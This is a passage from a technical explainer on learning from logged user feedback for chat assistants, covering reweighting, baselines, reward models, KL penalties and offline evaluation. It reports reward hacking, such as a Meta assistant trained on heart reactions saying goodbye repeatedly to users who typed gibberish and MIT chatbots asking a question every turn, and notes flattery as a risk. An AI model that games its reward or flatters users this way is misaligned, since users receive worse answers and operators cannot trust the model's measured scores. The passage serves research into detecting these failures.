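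Joachims and colleagues also considered using the trained model's own expected reward as the baseline, as is common when a model learns from fresh answers. That would have been about 0.9, far outside the good range. A baseline this high probably works badly because a model can match the best model's total by giving none of the logged answers. If b equals the best reweighted score, the best model's gains and losses cancel to 0, and a model that avoids the logged answers also gets 0. The repaired one-step-late method may have the same problem, because the score it subtracts approaches the same value as training goes on.

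The 2024 paper *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* restates BanditNet as a shift of the rewards. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that several estimators, including the reweighted one, lead to the same optimisation as subtracting a baseline. It also derives the baselines that minimise noise in the estimate or its gradient. An operator who calculates the baseline could avoid the many training runs needed to search for one.

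The search doesn't work with deterministic logs, because the check that the average weight is near 1 assumes that the old model had some chance of giving every answer. Without that check, the search would pick the highest reweighted score, which a model can reach by making most of the logged answers very unlikely. The operator can still subtract a baseline, but has to choose its value without the search. A common choice is the average reward in the log, which Kreutzer and colleagues recommend in their overview so that training discourages answers with below-average rewards.

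### Separating the method from the ratings at eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues tried to learn from eBay shoppers' star ratings using reweighting within mini-batches of 30, and saw no improvement. Either the reweighting or the ratings could have been at fault. An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to separate the two. The researchers kept the method but replaced the ratings with simulated ones that measured each translation's overlap with a human translation, and tested it separately on 62,162 product titles and 40,000 sentences of news commentary.

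| Training | eBay, shoppers' ratings | eBay, simulated ratings | News, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 28.38 | 27.55 |
| Batch reweighting | 28.19 | 30.19 | 27.54 |
| Batch reweighting, shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 28.20 | – |

With accurate ratings, the same method gained 1.81 BLEU points on product titles, and shuffling the ratings removed the gain. A batch of 30 can therefore provide a useful training signal, and the shoppers' ratings were probably the main reason for the failure. The comparison isn't perfect, because the shoppers rated translations from eBay's production system, while the simulation used translations from the starting model.

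Batch reweighting did not help on the news data, even though the ratings there were just as accurate. The log did contain usable information, since adding a reward model raised the score to 28.20. In the 2017 study, reweighting over the whole news log gained almost a point with an older translation system. The smaller batches may explain the difference, but so may the change from a system with 14 weights to a neural network that was already better at the task.

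These experiments also don't show how much the reweighting contributed, because the researchers didn't report the same training without it. They subtracted a running average of past rewards as well, and found this particularly helpful when rewards were noisy. Under exact batch reweighting, this subtraction should make almost no difference, because subtracting the same number from every reward in a batch leaves the updates unchanged.

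### Recent results with language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the idea on language models, but none uses a deterministic log of users' ratings.

Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small Qwen3 models to choose the subject of a bank customer's message from ten options. Yuan simulated the log of 5,000 choices from known answers and recorded only whether each choice was right. Each row was weighted by the inverse of its propensity, with the weights capped at 5 and divided by their average over the training part of the log. For models trained only on the right choices, the weights changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 0.4. Those weights don't depend on the model being trained, so dividing them by their average again only changes the step size.

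Learning from wrong choices as well as right ones made a much larger difference. Without weights, it raised accuracy from 90.5% to 93.1%, and from 61.5% to 82.7% on a second task, recognising emotions. But the old model had chosen partly at random. In 58% of the wrong choices in the banking log, it had picked something other than its top-ranked option, and a deterministic log would have none of these. A wrong choice is also more informative when it leaves only nine other options than when the model could write any text. Yuan didn't test BanditNet.

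*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains language models on one fresh answer per prompt and subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this gives failed answers a negative weight, so training makes them less likely. The calculation is nearly the same as batch reweighting with length normalisation, so the paper is the closest large-scale evidence that comparisons within a batch can work. For roughly the first 4,000 updates, models learned about as well from batches of 128 prompts with one answer each as from batches of 32 prompts with four answers each. But the method discards each answer after one use, so the model never drifts far from its data, whereas it would with an old log.

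Other work treats a batch statistic as a constant without ill effects because it uses the statistic for a different purpose. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) computes the effective sample size of the token weights in each batch, then uses it to cap the weights and to set how strongly the model is held near the one that wrote the answers. In a test where the answers came from a lower-precision copy of the model, a standard method fell below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while the paper's method stayed above it. The paper's method learns which answers are better from a separate comparison of several answers to the same prompt, which a user log seldom contains.

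When weights already favour the right examples, dividing them by their batch average seems to matter little. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried this in supervised fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.700.

### When to use it

Whether reweighting in mini-batches works depends on the log and on which calculation the software performs.

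| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The log has exploration, correct propensities and short lists of answers | BanditNet works, at the cost of several training runs |
| Deterministic log, short outputs, accurate and varied ratings | Batch reweighting can work, but it succeeded in only one of the two simulations |
| Deterministic log, long chat answers | Raw probabilities fail; with length normalisation, subtracting the average reward is simpler and does almost the same |
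| Nearly all ratings are the same | Use a baseline from the whole log, or put likes and dislikes in every batch |
| One-step-late reweighting alone | Treat it as a learning-rate setting, and subtract a baseline to discourage poor answers |

For most chat operators, a fixed baseline is the most practical choice. It works with any batch size and makes the assumption about unseen answers explicit. The usual KTO software is less predictable because its reference point depends on which answers share a mini-batch. But if the fixed baseline is above the reward of most logged answers, training will mostly lower the probability of the logged answers, so the operator should monitor that probability.

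Reweighting corrects a faulty objective, but it adds no information about answers missing from the log. Exact reweighting, batch reweighting and a baseline can all make disliked answers less likely, but if the support assistant has only ever given short answers, none of these methods can show whether long ones would be better.

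## Training a reward model to score unseen answers

A reward model predicts the feedback for any text, including text that no user has seen, so it can guide the assistant on what to write in place of a disliked answer. Reweighting and baselines can't do this. However, the reward model's predictions about unfamiliar text are guesses, and an assistant trained to maximise them will drift towards answers whose predicted feedback is too high.

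### From logged ratings to scores for new answers

The operator first trains the reward model to predict the feedback in each row of the log from the conversation and the answer. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer returns a single number. Then, as usual in this kind of training, the target policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the program also subtracts a penalty if the target policy has moved away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy made before training.

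Most reward models for chat learn from pairs of answers to the same request, whereas a log holds single ratings of answers to different requests. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. These labels were probably cleaner than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the annotators had compared two answers.

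### Correcting the predictions with logged feedback

Let r̂(x, y) be the predicted reward for answer y to request x, and let R̂(x) be the average predicted reward of the answers that the target policy would give to x. The *doubly robust* estimate of the target policy's value is the average over the log of

R̂(x) + (π(y | x) / p) × (r − r̂(x, y)).

The first term is the prediction. The second applies importance weighting to the prediction's errors instead of to the rewards.

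In the log of 1,000 requests where the support assistant chose the long style at random 5% of the time, users approved 40 of the 50 long answers. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts 50% approval for long answers. For a policy that always answers long, the first term is 0.50. The 40 approved answers have errors of +0.5 and the other 10 have errors of −0.5, which add up to 15. Each error has a weight of 20, so the correction is 15 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.30. The estimate is therefore 0.80, the correct figure.

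If the reward model had predicted 80%, the errors would have cancelled out (40 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = 0), and the estimate would have been 0.80 even with a wrong propensity. The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Good predictions also reduce noise, here lowering the standard error from 0.12 with plain importance weighting to 0.06.

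The correction is 0 for a style that the assistant never used. If the log contains only short answers, a policy that gives only long answers assigns every logged answer a probability of 0. The correction is then 0 in every row, and the estimate is just the reward model's prediction for long answers. If the model predicts 90% approval, the estimate is 90%, even if users would approve of only 20% of the long answers.

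For deterministic logs, Lawrence and colleagues replaced the importance weight with the reweighted probability and called the result a *doubly controlled* objective. It is the average over the log of

c × R̂(x) + (π(y | x) / the log's average π) × (r − c × r̂(x, y)),

where c is either 1 or the covariance of r and r̂ divided by the variance of r̂. The second choice stretches predictions that vary too little. It averaged 1.35 on the TED talks, where it significantly improved the translations. On the news texts it stayed close to 1 and made no significant difference.

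This version implicitly assumes that the reward model makes the same average error on unseen answers as on logged ones. Suppose the log holds only short answers, which 60% of users approve, and the reward model predicts 70% approval for short answers and 90% for long ones. For a policy that answers long half the time, the prediction is 0.80. Without reweighting, the correction is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.05, which fixes the error on short answers and leaves the prediction for long ones unchanged. With reweighting and c = 1, the correction is −0.10, which assumes that the model also overrates long answers by 10 points. The log has no long answers to check this against.

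A chat model could write too many different answers for the program to compute R̂(x) exactly, so the program samples a few answers from the model and averages their scores. A formula in Kreutzer and colleagues' overview counts each answer's probability twice, because it samples answers from the model and also multiplies each score by the answer's probability. The correction also needs predictions from a reward model that wasn't trained on the rows used for the correction, because errors on training rows are misleadingly small. To avoid this problem, the program can split the log in two, train a reward model on each half, and use the other half to correct that model's predictions.

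Chat developers often leave out the correction because the weights for whole responses vary so much. When Meta trained on users' heart reactions, for example, it used only reward models' scores.

A reward model can be useful even if it scores individual answers inaccurately. The reward model in the 2017 translation study, a set of ten decision trees, misjudged a typical TED translation by 15 BLEU points. But its average prediction was within 0.7 points of the true average, and it added to the gain on TED talks.

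### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model is trained on ratings of the old model's answers but has to score the new model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the old answers don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference in accuracy the reward-model generalization gap. More ratings of the old model's answers won't necessarily close it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data of that kind.

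Selecting answers by their scores makes the problem worse. Suppose users would approve of every draft 60% of the time, and the reward model's predictions have random errors of about 10 percentage points. If the program keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts, that draft's predicted approval will average about 70%, and with 100 drafts it will average about 85%. The true approval rate is 60% in both cases, so the apparent improvement is entirely prediction error.

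In practice, the reward model's errors tend to be largest for answers unlike those in the log, so selecting strongly for high scores can favour strange answers that are worse than the old ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the trained reward model's score kept rising while the score from a more reliable reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, eventually fell.

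### An early attempt with chatbots

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT ran into this problem in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), one of the first attempts to train chatbots from logged conversations. They put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 exchanges. They computed rewards from signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long replies from the user, and added a reward for asking questions.

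They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that would follow each possible next word. Each estimate uses the highest estimate among the words that could come after it, so the method tends to pick up overestimates and carry them back to earlier words. Overestimates benefit a learner that can explore, because they lead it to try the overrated words and correct its estimates from the results, but a learner with a fixed log can't make those corrections.

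The chatbot trained this way asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The second, called *pessimism*, was to run the estimator several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and use the lowest estimate.

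The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about 45,000 exchanges. Eighty people chatted with the resulting bots and rated them on five qualities, each from 1 to 7. The unrestricted bot's ratings added up to 8.7. Pessimism alone raised the total to 9.4, a difference well within the margin of error, and the penalty raised it to as much as 12.2.

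But the original language model scored 16.0 without any of this training. The penalised bots drew more of the rewarded signals from people, including laughter and positive sentiment, but they repeated themselves more and people liked them less. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the bots to settle on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. They also concede that their rewards didn't capture everything that makes a conversation good.

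### What the defences cost

The penalty that Jaques and colleagues used is now standard. Training maximises

the average of r̂(x, y) − β × log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over answers y written by the new model, where π₀ is the old model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. If the new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the logarithm is 9.8, so a β of 0.01 takes about 0.1 off the answer's score.

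The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y) / β).

To see the harm this can do in the support assistant example, suppose the old model gives the long style a probability of 5% but always shows its most probable answer, so users have seen only short answers. The reward model correctly predicts 60% approval for short answers and, with no feedback on long ones, predicts 80% for them. The table shows the result if the new model chooses between the styles at random according to its probabilities.

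| β | Share of long answers | Approval if users like 80% of long answers | Approval if they like 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no change) | 5% | 61% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 63% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 66% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 75% | 30% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The operator can't tell from the log which column applies. A β of 0.1 avoids most of the damage from a wrong guess but gives up about three-quarters of the possible gain from a right one.

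The penalty also measures distance from the old model's probabilities, not from the answers users saw. If the old model had given the long style a probability of 40% instead of 5%, the penalty for always answering long would fall from 3.0 × β to 0.9 × β, even though the log would contain no more evidence about long answers. The penalty is therefore good at keeping the text fluent, as in the MIT experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the text's content.

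Pessimistic methods try to estimate directly how much evidence is missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the common approach of training several reward models and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. Suppose three of them predict 61%, 60% and 59% approval for a short answer, and 90%, 70% and 50% for a long one. Averaging the predictions gives the long answer the higher score (70% against 60%), but using the lowest prediction gives it to the short one (59% against 50%). Choosing the short answer avoids the risk that users dislike the long one, but if users do prefer long answers, the operator may never find out. Reward models trained on the same log can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right.

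An operator can instead retrain the reward model as the assistant changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this without new ratings, by giving more weight to the labelled answers that the current model would be likely to write. This helps only if some of the labelled answers resemble the assistant's new answers.

Stopping training early is simpler, but the operator needs to know when to stop. The rising score from the reward model used in training doesn't show this, so the operator can compare it with the score from a second reward model that isn't used to train the assistant. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the assistant is exploiting quirks of the first model. The check works best if the second model learned from different data.

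### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

The largest published test of a reward model trained on users' reactions is Han and colleagues' work on Meta AI, where users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to continued use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who like an assistant may both send more hearts and come back more often.

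The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a million responses. They raised the proportion with hearts from one in a thousand to one in ten so that the model had enough positive examples to learn from. This inflates the predicted probabilities but doesn't necessarily change which responses score highest. On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for judging tone.

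The reward model predicts whether a user will leave a heart reaction, which is not the same as whether the user was satisfied. To separate the two, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes using one predictor for whether the user was satisfied and another for whether the user would react at all. It tested the idea on simulated reactions.

Next, Han and colleagues checked the predictions against live results. They had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 requests, then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts measured when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, which is strong evidence that the score can rank new models. But none of the ten had been trained to raise the score, so the comparison doesn't show what happens once a model learns to exploit it.

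The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, both from reward models trained on experts' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight on the Love score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score had its own set of requests, and a penalty limited drift from the starting model. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

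| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave 9.7% more hearts at the lower weight and 28% more at the higher one, although the 28% increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The predicted scores rose somewhat more, by 18% and 33%, but both increases fall within the study's margins of error for the live gains, which are 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The 9.7% gain was only just significant, so it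 is much less certain than the 28% gain.

Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method raised hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Their figures don't support this for the higher weight, where the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Safety violations also rose slightly with both weights.

The clearest example of reward hacking was that the assistant said goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Several reward models trained on this log would probably all have given goodbyes high scores, because goodbyes did correlate with hearts even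 though they didn't cause them.

But the goodbyes can't explain most of the gain. If they doubled the chance of a heart, the extra 2 percentage points of messages containing "bye" would raise total hearts by only about 2%. The more visible change was a cheerier tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could count the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a needless goodbye wouldn't raise the reward.

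### Why a later Meta team stopped training directly on user signals

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether the user would continue the conversation. They concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct training rewards, for reasons that would apply to many assistants:

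- Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- The share of positive ratings varies by topic, so the reward model can score well by recognising the topic.
- The reward model relies on the user's mood in earlier turns instead of the quality of the latest response.

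Nie and colleagues therefore used paid annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They kept the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose which generated responses to train on.

A reward model based on annotators' judgments can fail too. The twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a live test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a gap like this between the two models as a warning, and aims to keep the predicted win rate at about 60% and below 65%. It followed this rule for the next three versions, which did better. But the limit is based on one clear failure and applies to Meta's reward models, so another operator would have to find its own.

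The study also shows how quickly a reward model goes out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred response 73% of the time on its latest batch of logged conversations, but only 57% of the time on the next month's batch. On comparisons from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, which is chance level. Retraining on the new batches restored most of the loss. Recent requests also worked better for training than old ones. In a live test, a model trained on requests from the latest version's traffic raised activity per user by 10.6% over one trained on requests from earlier versions.

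Some unwanted habits come from sources other than the reward model. When the team removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Whether a reward model can replace exploration

Kreutzer and colleagues argue for training a reward model because learning to predict feedback is arguably easier than learning to write good answers, and the trained model can supply unlimited feedback on answers outside the log. In one of their studies, a few hundred rated translations were enough to train a reward model that significantly improved a translation system. They add that nobody had yet measured how much bias comes from replacing real feedback with a model's predictions.

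The reward model only extends patterns from answers that users saw. Suppose the support assistant's short answers run from 40 to 60 words, and approval rises from 58% at 40 words to 62% at 60. A straight line would predict 110% approval for a 300-word answer. A neural network would give a more plausible number, but the log contains no data to check it against.

How much this matters depends on what is new about the answer. If the new model combines familiar elements in a new way, such as a clear explanation from one topic and a friendly tone from another, the reward model was trained on feedback about each element. Meta's ten earlier models probably combined familiar elements like this, which would explain why the predictions were so accurate. If the new model does something the old one never did, the prediction depends on assumptions built into the reward model.

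Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* that if a new generator writes answers that the old model could not have produced, the log doesn't determine the value of those answers, and the new generator may turn out worse than the old model. Their alternative avoids such answers. It sorts the logged answers into a few broad types, predicts the reward of each type for each kind of request, and picks the best type among those the old model used often enough. The old model then generates answers until it produces one of that type.

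With this method, the support assistant that gives long answers 5% of the time has to generate about 20 answers on average to get a long one. But the operator doesn't have to assume that a new model's long answers are as good as the old model's, because the old model still writes them. In a film-recommendation test with simulated users, the method raised the average reward from 0.10 to 0.24. It can't improve the answers within a type, and it can't help an assistant whose log contains only one type of answer.

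## Estimating the new model's quality before release

A model trained on the log usually scores well on its training objective, but this is weak evidence that users will prefer it. Before any user sees the model's answers, the operator can run four checks: predicting feedback on held-out rows, estimating the model's value from the log, having people or other models judge newly generated answers, and testing for faults that users don't report. None of these checks includes users' reactions to the new model, so each can miss something.

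### Predicting held-out feedback

Before training, the operator sets aside some rows, ideally the most recent, to test how well the reward model predicts the feedback recorded in them. A poor result is a reason to stop, but a good one shows only that the predictions are accurate for the old model's answers.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) show in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* how often offline estimates can be wrong. They trained a classifier on a Meta assistant's log to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Candidate assistants then answered 4,832 fixed test cases, and the researchers compared the classifier's average scores with the results of later live tests. The scores gave a confident prediction in 72 of 113 comparisons from eight live tests. Of these predictions, 24 were right and 31 were wrong, while the live result was unclear for the other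 17. All 31 wrong predictions were among the 32 confident ones that compared models of different capability tiers.

Li and colleagues corrected this by combining the classifier's score with three other facts known before the test, including whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower tier. Of the combination's 75 confident predictions, 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction. But they had fitted its weights to earlier live tests, so an operator with only a feedback log couldn't have made this correction. For models in the same tier, the combination was not clearly better than the classifier alone.

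### Estimating the model's value from the log

If the log contains exploration and correct propensities, importance weighting can estimate the new model's value without a reward model, but the estimates can still be badly wrong. In their 2017 translation study, Lawrence and colleagues sampled translations of 10,000 sentences at random from the old system. They used this log to estimate the BLEU score of a system tuned directly on human translations, then compared the estimate with the true score. The table shows the average error over five random draws of the log.

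| Method | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +4.00 | −7.78 |
| Doubly robust | +7.98 | +6.63 |
| Doubly robust, tuned reward model | +6.07 | +0.95 |

On test sentences, the tuned system beat the old one by about 2.8 points, and five of the six estimation errors are larger than that difference. On news, reweighting would have made the better system look several points worse than the old one. The reweighted estimates varied by less than a point between draws, so repeating the estimation would not have revealed the problem.

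Lawrence and colleagues attribute the doubly robust overestimates to their reward model, which tended to predict scores that were too high, even though this kind of model had been accurate on average for logged translations. They conclude that standard off-policy evaluation can be applied to translation when the log is randomised. That conclusion is too generous, since only one of the six estimates was close to the truth.

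Estimates are much more accurate when the assistant has few options to choose from. Rome, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons on off-policy methods from a notification component of a chatbot*, describe a Comcast support assistant that opens with a card about internet problems, a card about TV problems, or no card. They used earlier logs to estimate how often users would click on the cards chosen by two new models, then ran both models live. The table shows the errors of the reweighted estimates relative to the live click rates.

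| Log | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice uniformly at random | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| Random choice, with odds set by type of customer | +1.5% | +3.2% |
| Production model, always its top choice | +4.2% | +15.0% |

For model A, the production log had a larger effective sample size than the uniformly random log (3,694 against 1,996), but its error was more than four times as large.

Without reweighting, the estimates were 42% to 91% too low, because the formula divided by the number of cards in the log instead of the number the new model would have shown. In the uniformly random log, model A's choices matched 1,996 of the 65,582 logged cards. Each of these had a weight of 3, so the average weight was 0.09 instead of 1. Reweighting removed this error.

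Rome and colleagues recommend first testing the estimation method on the current model, whose performance the operator already knows. The log for this test must come from a different policy, because an estimate made from the model's own log would equal the average feedback in that log.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that a policy of heavy tool use had the highest average reward in a deployed health coach's logs but harmed users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The finding is tentative because the sample was small and the researchers had to reconstruct the propensities.

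### Why a log from a greedy model is a poor test

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested how well logs from different learning methods could be used to evaluate other policies. They converted 525 classification datasets into bandit problems and used each method's log to estimate the value of choosing uniformly at random. They knew the true value, because a random choice among K options with one correct label is right 1/K of the time.

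Logs from a greedy method, which always picks the option it currently rates best, gave poor estimates, as did logs from two other methods that learned efficiently. Logs from epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the best-rated option but sometimes picks any option at random, gave better estimates, particularly on larger datasets. However, epsilon-greedy performed worse than the greedy method on more datasets than it performed better.

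Bietti and colleagues describe evaluating a uniformly random policy as an extreme task and use it as a proxy for evaluating any policy. A new assistant that closely resembles the old one would be easier to evaluate. But an operator also wants to evaluate models that behave differently, and logs from a greedy policy are of little use for that.

### Judging fresh answers

Importance weighting over the exact text of answers is impractical for most chat models. The operator can instead have the old and new models answer the same stored requests and ask people or a language model to judge the answers. This method can evaluate answers that aren't in the log, but it relies on the judge's opinion instead of the user's.

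Developers usually test a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that this isn't enough, because the judge's error rates can differ between the old and new models. Suppose 63% of the old model's answers are good and 65% of the new model's are. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones gives pass rates of 58.6% and 60.3%, so the new model still scores higher, but by only 1.7 points. If the judge instead passes only 87% of the new model's good answers, perhaps because their style lowers its ratings, the new model's pass rate falls to 58.3%, and a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. To detect the problem, the operator can have people label a sample of answers from both models and measure the judge's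 error rates on each.

The reward model used in training can't also be the judge of the new model. Training favours answers that the reward model overrates, so its errors become more common in the new model's answers. Suppose both models give good answers 60% of the time, and the reward model passes 90% of good answers from either. If it passes 5% of the old model's bad answers but 25% of the new model's, the pass rates are 56% and 64%. The new model appears 8 points better, though its quality hasn't changed. A judge trained on different data is less likely to share these errors.

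Even an accurate judge may measure something that doesn't affect users' behaviour. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) treats agreement with human judges as necessary but not sufficient for user benefit. Schultzberg examined 183 live headline tests from the website Upworthy, using a language model as a judge to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, differences in these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The model rated clarity rather than appeal, so the result mainly shows the danger of having a judge rate the wrong quality.

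An operator with a record of past live tests can check how often a judge correctly predicts the results of those tests, but should compare that success rate with the rate for a trivial rule. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of live tests consist mostly of changes that won. A judge that always prefers the changed version is therefore correct about 75% to 85% of the time on these collections, but is useless for deciding what to release.

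### Testing behaviour that users do not rate

Users can't report a false statement they believe, and they may enjoy flattery that harms them. The operator therefore needs separate tests for false claims, unsafe help, needless refusals and flattery. Simple statistics on the same requests are also useful, such as average answer length, the share of answers that ask a question, and phrases that have become more common. Before release, these could reveal a habit like the unnecessary goodbyes of Meta's assistant.

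Tests of this kind can easily miss rare faults. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a safety test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 10,000 failures per million prompts.

Tests of single answers also miss faults that develop over a conversation. Li and colleagues continued their test conversations with a simulated user. In one set of 130 comparisons, the F1 score for agreement with live results rose from 68% with no extra turns to 82% with three, then fell to 76% with eight. In a larger set, the gain from three extra turns was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Long simulations may drift from what real users would say.

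No set of tests covers every fault, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update.

### When users choose their own model

Many products let users choose between a quick model and a more capable one. Comparing the two models' logged ratings can then be misleading, because the models may serve different groups of users. Suppose the capable model satisfies 80% of users with easy requests and 60% with hard ones, while the quick model satisfies 70% and 40%. If 90% of the quick model's requests are easy and 90% of the capable model's are hard, the overall rates are 67% for the quick model and 62% for the capable one, even though the capable model does better on both kinds of request.

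An operator who recorded the difficulty of each request could compare the models on similar requests, but users also differ in ways that the log doesn't record, such as how strict they are. If strict users prefer the capable model, that model will get lower ratings even for the same answer to the same request. This is *confounding*, in which a hidden trait affects both the choice of model and the rating. A larger log would make the estimated difference between the models more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

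Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small experiment can solve this. They combine three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose the model
- a small experiment that assigns users to models at random and records their ratings
- a simulator that runs any of the models again on stored requests.

Let r*(x, m) be the average reward in the experiment for answer m to request x. Their theorem states that

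value of a model for request x = the average of r*(x, m) over the answers m that the simulator draws from that model.

The experiment provides unbiased scores for the simulator's answers, and averaging these scores over the experiment's requests gives the model's overall value. The formula doesn't use the large log, so the comparison is valid without it.

The log can then make the estimate less noisy. For example, a reward model trained on the log may rank answers correctly but score them all too low because strict users gave most of the ratings. Measuring this error requires ratings from the experiment. A few hundred could be enough, though that is too few to train a good reward model from scratch.

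The theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and their simulated answers must be ones that could have appeared there. The simulator needs every input that affected the original answer, and a rating must mean the same thing in all the data. A user's hidden traits can affect the answer only through the recorded request, which limits the theorem to single exchanges. Since exact texts rarely recur, the operator must estimate r* with a reward model that generalises between similar answers.

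Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimation methods on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. A language model had scored the summaries, and they simulated the log and the experiment by resampling the scored summaries. In 48 settings, they measured each method's *regret*, the reward lost by recommending the wrong model for an article.

| Method | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
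|---|---|---|
| Fit the log and experiment together, choosing the log's weight by tests on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Fit the log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Fit the experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Fit the log, then correct it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Fit the log, then correct it with both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learn features from the log, then fit the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

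The log helped most when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 logged rows and 20 experimental ratings, the combined fit had a regret of 0.0128, versus 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 versus 0.0128. The log alone came second overall, so confounding can't have hurt the results much in this benchmark, which makes the benchmark a weak test of how well the methods remove confounding.

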